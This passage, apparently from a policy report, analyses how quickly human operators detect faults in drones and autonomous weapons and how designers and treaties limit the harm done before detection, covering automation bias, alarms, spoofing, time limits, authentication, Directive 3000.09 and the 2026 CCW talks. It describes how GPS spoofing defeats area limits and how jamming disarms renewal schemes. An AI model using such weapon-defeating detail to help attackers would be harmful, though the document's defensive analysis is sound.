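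In the case study, which used a 10-by-10 grid, plans could guarantee only a smaller chance of a correct judgement when the first check came later. A check after six moves was a good compromise because it was almost as reliable as one after seven or eight and required less of a detour. If the first check came after more than nine moves, no plan could guarantee that the drone would avoid the hazards until then. Capping the number of checks at four or fewer would give the operator less to do, but the cleverest possible attacker could then always keep the drone from reaching its target.

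In *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games*, Elfar, Wang and Pajic (2019) applied the method to a different map, an 8-by-8 grid. The drone needed at least three checks, and with three its chance of reaching the target was between 33.7% and 94.4%, depending on what the attacker did. A check was most likely to detect the attack at the fourth move if the attack could begin after the second, and at the third move if it could begin after the first. The two-move gap probably gives the drone time to drift far enough for the two places to look different.

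These results are calculations about moves on a grid, so they don't give a detection delay in seconds. In the test with people, participants with enough time found the places a spoofed drone might reach harder to mistake for the target on the recommended route than on the shortest route. But this test was also limited, because participants judged still pictures instead of following a schedule during a mission.

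The model also leaves out the operator's skill and current workload, and it assumes that repeating a check doesn't change its chance of success. Someone who has confused two road junctions once may well do so again, which would make later checks less useful. Building the model for eight moves took about an hour and a half on an ordinary processor, so a crew could not rebuild it whenever the mission changed.

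Even a simple timetable for checks could shorten the delay considerably. In the earlier example, an operator with four drones who compared camera and map on one look in ten took 24 minutes on average to notice a fault. If the operator instead compared them for each drone every ten minutes, with the same 80% chance of success, the mean delay would be 7.5 minutes. At 30 seconds a check, this would take a fifth of the operator's time.

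### Giving a task back for ten minutes

Another approach is to interrupt the automation and have operators do the task themselves for a while. If they stopped checking the machine because it had been reliable, this may get them to check it again.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions with a simulation much like the one from the complacency experiments, in which the computer watched the gauges. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had monitored the gauges poorly until then did so. The remaining participants left the gauges to the computer throughout.

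Participants in every group detected few of the computer's failures in the first 40 minutes. After ten minutes of doing the task manually, the two groups that had received it back detected significantly more. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so the benefit may or may not last through a long shift.

A later experiment did not reproduce the result. *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (Stader, Leavens and colleagues, 2013) compared the original simulation software with a newer version, and old screens with modern ones. Four groups took over the gauges halfway through, while a fifth never did. Taking over had no significant effect on the share of failures participants detected. Mouloua worked on both experiments, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the difference. But with 60 participants split into five groups, the experiment could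 have missed a moderate benefit. The software version did have a significant effect, so how easily people notice a faulty gauge may depend as much on how it looks as on who was last in charge of it.

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* recommends returning work to people when things are quiet, because too little work can be as disastrous as too much. An operator who would otherwise be bored can fly a drone by hand for ten minutes with little downside, but one with nine other drones in trouble doesn't have time to.

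Operators could notice spoofing sooner if they took back some of the navigation, for example by working out the drone's position from the camera picture. Steering by hand wouldn't expose it, because a spoofed drone still responds correctly to every command.

### Training with failures that really happen

Many operators learn about failures from a warning in the manual. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing a failure works better than a warning. They trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automatic aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. All the students learned that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

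The students then worked for 100 minutes with an aid that detected the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of those who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice this fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced failures in training. The students who had experienced failures had also looked up about a third more information per minute when nothing seemed wrong (19.1 items against 14.4).

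The difference had disappeared by the next fault that the automation missed, three faults later. Only 22.2% of the students without failure training overlooked that one, compared with 18.2% of the others. Those without the training had apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. A failure in a simulator does little harm, but on a military mission the first one might destroy the drone.

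The training did not carry over to a different kind of failure. The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who made this mistake had looked at all the information needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not look for missed faults any more often.

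A drone operator would need practice with each main kind of failure, because someone who has trained with a detector that misses spoofing may still believe it when it wrongly reports a broken sensor. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports that a failure affects operators more strongly than a period of reliable operation, so a few failures in training could have a large effect. But Bahner and colleagues tested their students soon after training, while a real fault may come months later.

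Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) are less hopeful. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they conclude that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely so heavily on an automatic aid that one overlooks problems it fails to detect and follows its bad advice. The students' results are compatible with this, since failure training made overlooked faults much rarer but did not eliminate them. A project at the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), which does research for the US Department of Defense, proposes simulations in which military personnel experience the symptoms of different cyber-attacks. The researchers expect personnel to learn to stay suitably suspicious even without an alert, but they present this as an aim, not a test result.

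### Alarms that state how sure they are

When most alarms are false, operators can ignore them all or check them all. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, point out that ignoring them harms safety, while checking them all takes time from other work. They examine likelihood alarms as an alternative. These add a level between "fault" and "no fault", such as "possible fault", so the operator can decide how urgently to check.

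The position monitor from the earlier calculation shows what this could gain. It raised one false alarm every 11.6 days. Suppose it also displays "possible fault" when the evidence reaches half the usual threshold. With the same independent errors, the delays would be:

| Shift in position | Mean delay until the full alarm | Mean delay until "possible fault" | One false "possible fault" every |
|---|---|---|---|
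| 5 metres | 24 seconds | 12 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Half a metre | 25 minutes | 11 minutes | 3.9 hours |

For the large shift, the early warning saves 12 seconds, but the operator may well take that long to find the right screen. For the small shift, it saves 14 minutes but produces about six false warnings a day. An aircraft with 100 such monitors would produce about 620 false warnings a day, and operators would soon ignore "possible fault" messages.

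The experimental results are mostly discouraging. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a task like steering an aircraft while an alert helped them watch for conflicting traffic. Three levels of alert brought no benefit over two. Colcombe's dissertation, which reports four experiments with the same kind of traffic display, likewise found that likelihood alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a lower alarm threshold.

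These works disagree about how false alarms affect an operator's other tasks. In the dissertation, aids with more false alarms made people worse at those tasks. Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots did better at their other task as false alerts became more common, because they complied with fewer of them. They consider a higher false alarm rate justified because alerting systems that missed conflicts seemed to be harmful. A higher rate may not be justified for drone operators, who have fewer ways to check an alert.

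The best type of alarm may also depend on how reliable the detector is. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tests this in simulated metro baggage checks, combining three types of advice with three levels of reliability.

### Showing that two sources disagree

An operator who has to look up two positions and compare them may not bother. If a single map on the Royal Majesty had shown both the GPS and the Loran-C positions, the officers would have seen them slowly moving apart.

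For a drone, a display could draw the GPS position and the position from the inertial unit on the same map, with a line between them, so that the operator cross-checks the two with every look at the map. In the earlier formula, this raises the chance that a look reveals the fault without making each look take longer. The students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the evidence, which suggests that access to data is not enough and that the display should make the contradiction obvious.

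The line would also appear when nothing is wrong, because the inertial unit drifts. If the display marked every gap as a fault, it would soon resemble GAO's permanently red detector. It could instead draw a circle around the inertial position that grows with the expected drift, so the operator would worry only when the GPS position lies outside it. The circle would eventually grow so large that a spoofed GPS position could fall inside it, and the operator would then need the camera.

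Disagreement between sources also doesn't show which one is wrong. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, found that trained people adapted less than ideally when one of several overlapping instruments failed in a simulated control panel. A display that shows disagreement could help the operator detect a fault sooner but still leave them to diagnose it. It would also give false reassurance on aircraft that use GPS to correct the inertial position.

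### How many vehicles should one person watch?

Limiting the number of vehicles per operator shortens the wait between looks at each one. Under the assumptions of the earlier formula, an operator who spends 30 seconds on each drone and has an 80% chance of spotting a fault on each look can watch five drones and still notice one within two minutes on average.

A lower limit on drones per operator requires more staff, though. Filling one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before leave and sickness. For a fleet of 40 drones, going from ten drones per operator to five would add four posts, or about 17 people, and halve the mean delay. In the earlier example, comparing camera and map on every look instead of one in ten shortened the delay far more without extra staff, although the real reduction would be smaller if the comparison made each look longer.

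The ratio of uncrewed aircraft to operators also leaves out what else each operator has to do. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, gave a planning figure of two uncrewed wingmen for each of 500 crewed fighters. Two would be few for someone at a console with no other duties, but a fighter pilot also has an aircraft to fly and possibly an enemy to fight. The Reaper that crashed in Nevada had a whole ground crew for one aircraft, and they still didn't recognise that the throttle settings were wrong.

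The useful limit on the number of vehicles for a given system would have to come from trials with its real displays and tasks. Testers could introduce faults without telling the operators and measure how long the operators take to notice them with different numbers of vehicles. Counting completed missions wouldn't establish this limit, because most missions contain no hidden fault.

### Does a second watcher help?

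If each of two people has an 80% chance of spotting a fault, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is 96%. How much time this saves depends on how they divide the work. For four drones and 30 seconds per drone, the earlier formula gives:

| Arrangement | Mean delay |
|---|---|
| One person watches all four | 90 seconds |
| Two people look at the same drone at the same time | 65 seconds |
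| Each person watches two drones | 45 seconds |
| Both watch all four, half a round apart | 45 seconds |

Two operators who check the same drone together gain the least, because each drone still goes unwatched for as long as it would with one operator. Splitting the fleet between them halves the delay, but if one of them never compares the camera with the map, nobody makes that comparison for that operator's drones. If both operators check every drone, half a round apart, the second sees each drone a minute after the first and may catch a fault that the first tends to miss.

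All of these figures assume that the watchers make mistakes independently, which is the proposal's weak point. Each watcher may check less carefully because they believe the other will catch anything important. Both may also use the same misleading display, in which case adding more watchers would not help. Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, so adding a colleague does not guarantee independent judgement.

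When the captain of the Royal Majesty asked the second officer about the buoy, the officer answered from the GPS, so the captain took the GPS reading for a sighting. The lookouts were more useful because they watched the sea and not the map, but the second officer could dismiss their reports.

In a comparable arrangement for a drone crew, one person would work out the position from the camera without seeing the GPS map, while the other followed the map. The person using the camera would need the authority to order a check when the two positions differed.

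## What limits the harm done before anyone notices?

Two people monitoring a weapon on separate maps can still miss a slow drift for an hour. Designers can plan for such delays by restricting what the weapon can do in that hour. These restrictions reduce damage potential, the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it, although they don't shorten the detection delay. Some of them work even if nobody notices the fault.

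### Limits on time, area, targets and attacks

Suppose an armed drone carries eight missiles, and an undetected fault makes it attack a wrong target every 15 minutes (invented figures). The drone can't make more wrong attacks than it has missiles, than its software permits, or than it has time for:

| Limit | Most wrong attacks |
|---|---|
| Ammunition only | 8 |
| Permission to fire ends after one hour | 4 |
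| Two attacks per mission | 2 |

The one-hour limit halves the worst case because a timer ends the attacks even if no one has detected the fault. The timer has to keep working when the rest of the software fails, so it should run on separate, simple hardware. It also needs its own clock, because a spoofer can falsify GPS time as well as position.

A limit on area is weaker against spoofing. If false signals shift the drone's reported position 3 kilometres to the east, the area in which it can actually fire moves 3 kilometres to the west. That area then includes a village just outside the original western boundary, and the software detects no violation. A limit on flight time restricts the area more dependably. A drone that flies at 185 kilometres an hour and must come down after 20 minutes can't get more than about 62 kilometres from its launch point in still air, whatever position its receiver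 reports.

Limiting the types of target a system can strike reduces the risk to civilians when its information is out of date. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. A tank or a military radar is much less likely to change status this way, so a late strike on one carries less risk for civilians.

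Even if each weapon is limited, many weapons with the same flaw can together do a lot of harm. Scharre therefore asks militaries to consider the "aggregate damage potential" of all weapons of one type operating at the same time. If 50 drones share the flaw in the example, a limit of two attacks each still allows 100 wrong attacks. Commanders would also have to restrict how many drones fly at once.

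### What a time limit costs

A time limit makes a weapon less useful as well as less dangerous. Suppose a loitering weapon can circle for two and a half hours, and the enemy radar it is meant to destroy will switch on at a random moment in that period. With a one-hour limit, the weapon has only a 40% chance of still being in the air when the radar comes on. If a friendly radar that it would mistake for the enemy's also switches on at a random moment in that period, the chance that the weapon is there to attack it falls to 40% too.

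Three weapons launched in turn could together circle for as long as one weapon without the limit. The crew could check each one before launch and hold back the second if the first had gone wrong, provided they learned of the failure within the hour.

Some missions can't fit within a short time limit. A drone that needs almost five hours to reach its target can't stop flying after one hour. Its designers could instead apply the time limit to its permission to fire, starting the timer when the drone reaches the target area. But if the drone recognises the area by GPS alone, a spoofer can start the timer in the wrong place.

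### Renewing permission

Periodic renewal is more flexible. The weapon may attack only while it has current permission, which an operator has to renew, for example, every half hour. If no renewal arrives, even because the communications link has broken, the weapon stops attacking.

How much this helps with a hidden fault depends on what the operator checks before renewing. If each check has an 80% chance of revealing the fault, the earlier formula for repeated looks gives a mean delay of 22.5 minutes. If the operator usually skips comparing the camera with the map, the chance falls to 8% and the mean delay rises to six hours. Renewing out of habit gives no protection, but a fixed limit that nobody can extend still applies.

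Renewal also gives the enemy an easy way to disarm the weapon, by jamming the link when a renewal is due. A longer interval between renewals gives the operator more chances to get one through, but it leaves a faulty weapon armed for longer.

### Checking who sent a command

An attacker who can send commands may be able to extend the time limit or renew the permission. To prevent this, the operator's station and the weapon can share a secret key. The station uses the key and the command to calculate a short code, which it sends with the command. The weapon repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ. With a 128-bit code, a random guess succeeds about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. Each command also needs a new serial number, because an attacker could otherwise record a genuine renewal and send it again later.

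This check should stop someone who merely poses as the operator, as the Ukrainian unit did with Russian drones. It can't prevent jamming or false GPS signals, and it fails if the attacker steals the key or breaks into the operator's station. It also can't catch a genuine order that is a mistake, like the one that readied the Patriot launchers before the F-18 was shot down.

Authentication becomes more important as the machine does more. Defense One points out that an attacker has to replicate the operator's controls to hijack a remotely piloted aircraft, but only has to change the high-level instructions of a more autonomous one and let it carry them out. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017), by an analyst for the US Joint Staff, describes an enemy taking control of an autonomous weapon as the worst case of a cyber attack. It calls for fail-safes that limit the effects of a compromise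 as well as its likelihood.

### Human circuit breakers

Scharre regards a person who must approve each attack as a natural fail-safe. A Defense One article develops the same idea with an example from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, an automated trade interacted with high-speed trading programs, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices plunge. The article proposes "human circuit breakers" to halt an autonomous weapon that begins to fail, and "human firewalls" to guard against hacking and spoofing.

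But a stock exchange can halt trading automatically, because it measures prices continuously and controls the computers on which people trade. A person can halt a distant weapon only under several conditions:

- They have noticed that something is wrong.
- The link works, and the weapon still obeys commands. Defense One acknowledges that software "kill switches" depend on both.
- Enough time remains for the command to make a difference.

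The most serious limitation of a human circuit breaker here is that it cannot stop a fault nobody has detected. It is better at preventing a repetition. In the example of the drone with eight missiles, an operator who learns of the first wrong attack and stops the drone within ten minutes prevents the other seven. If the drone attacked every ten seconds, it would fire its last missile 70 seconds after the first.

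Scharre says that, in addition to correction, effective control requires operators to predict when a system will fail, so that they use it only where it will work. Limits on time and area can help because they leave operators with fewer situations to predict.

### A data link can stop a weapon or expose it

An open link gives both operators and attackers a way to reach the weapon, and cutting it shuts out both. Designers can choose something in between:

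- A link that only transmits lets the weapon report faults and accepts no commands. An enemy can't hijack the weapon through it, but its owners can't stop the weapon either, and the transmissions may reveal where it is.
- A link that accepts only a "stop" command limits what a forger can do. A false command would disarm the weapon but couldn't send it after friendly forces.
- A link that opens for one minute every half hour is exposed about 3% of the time. A command to stop would wait almost 15 minutes on average.

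The risk of a false "stop" is probably worth taking for a weapon that searches a wide area, because the usual result is a wasted mission. The risk is harder to accept for a gun that protects a ship, because an attacker could want the gun to stop.

### Why there is no single safe default

Designers also have to decide what a system does when its link fails. To be safe, this default has to suit the system and its surroundings:

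| System | Possible default after lost link | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed aircraft | Stop attacking, then circle or fly home | The stored route is wrong, or the fuel runs out |
| Missile | Continue to the target a person chose, or destroy itself over an empty area | Civilians have reached the target, or debris hits someone |
| Defensive gun | Hold fire, or keep firing at incoming missiles | A missile gets through, or the gun hits a friendly aircraft |

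An aircraft usually has enough fuel to wait for the link to return, so it loses little if it stops attacking. Flying home is safe only if the stored instructions work, and the Fire Scout's did not. An emergency landing in enemy territory could let the enemy capture the aircraft.

A missile can't wait in the same way, because if its engine stops, it falls with its warhead. Over a city, self-destruction may be no safer than continuing to a military target. The HARM's flight is so short that a person's choice of target has little time to become outdated, but a weapon that searches for hours needs a stricter default.

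A defensive gun can stop firing, which is safer for nearby friendly aircraft but may be fatal for the ship's crew. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last 3 kilometres in ten seconds, which leaves hardly any time to restore a link. If the gun's crew is beside it, they can switch it off by hand.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The US military's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines failure broadly, including human error, malfunctions, software errors, degraded communications, cyber attacks, jamming and spoofing. The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and it explicitly does not require the lowest possible risk.

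Several of its requirements bear on delay or its consequences:

- Ending engagements: a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.
- Displays: trained operators must be able to understand the display readily. It must give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
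- Tampering: the design must include cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that interference could cause.
- Correction: before a weapon enters service, tests must show that programmers can change its software quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour in time.

The directive also adopts the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One of them calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it sets no time limit for either.

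Like any area limit, the requirement to end engagements can be defeated by spoofing. If a spoofed weapon leaves its area but still reports a position inside it, the requirement won't cause it to stop or consult the operator. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't cover a hijacked reconnaissance drone.

Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle was not to attack targets that an operator had not already selected before communications failed. The 2023 text has no separate rule of this kind. It includes lost link only as a possible cause of failure, under "communications degradation".

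Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they target objects and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, still listed January 2023 as the latest update to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the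 Pentagon met it.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April. In the doctrine, the Pentagon foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If practice moves towards monitoring, the limits built into a weapon will matter more, because the weapon will no longer stop for approval before each attack.

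### The UN draft and the Red Cross proposals

International talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on these weapons worked from a shared draft. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group had already called on states in its 2023 report to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations.

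The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, adds the number of engagements to those limits. It also says that states should:

- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter;
- ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission settings without a person, including through machine learning during the mission;
- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", or build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation, or do both;
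- provide understandable displays and reduce automation bias as far as possible.

A state could therefore satisfy the provision on deactivation with a weapon that has no link, provided it shuts itself down. The draft gives no figure for "timely", although the same convention set such deadlines in its 1996 rules on landmines. At least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Those rules limit how long a forgotten mine stays dangerous, even if nobody finds it.

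The draft was provisional. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists several later versions and a final report. The experts adopted the final report by consensus in early September 2026, according to a UN transcript. States still read the provisions on human control differently. Türkiye says in another UN transcript that they should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

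The ICRC considered the July 2026 draft of that report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. It wanted to keep the ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, along with the provisions on testing and predictability. It also sought a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and asked states to restore a restriction from earlier drafts that would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

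### The 2026 review conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Before the meeting, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for a ban on weapons that people can't adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Such a ban might also make faults easier for operators to recognise.

The talks ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Ziegler (2026) describes this outcome as only a minimal consensus in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and decisions need the consent of all members. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reports that states agreed to keep working on a possible international instrument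 until 2028, without committing to making it binding.

### None of the three texts sets a maximum time to detection

Civil aviation limits the time to alert, but the 2023 directive, the December 2025 UN draft and the ICRC's paper set no comparable limit. A separate limit for each weapon would be more practical than one for all weapons, since ten minutes is longer than a HARM's whole flight but a small part of a Harpy's.

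The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if it fails. If a second wrong attack by the drone with eight missiles would be unacceptable, operators would have to detect the fault, diagnose it, decide what to do and respond less than 15 minutes after the first attack, since the attacks come 15 minutes apart. Testers could introduce the fault without warning and check whether operators stop the drone in time. The directive requires realistic testing, but it doesn't require anyone to set such a time limit or measure whether operators meet it.
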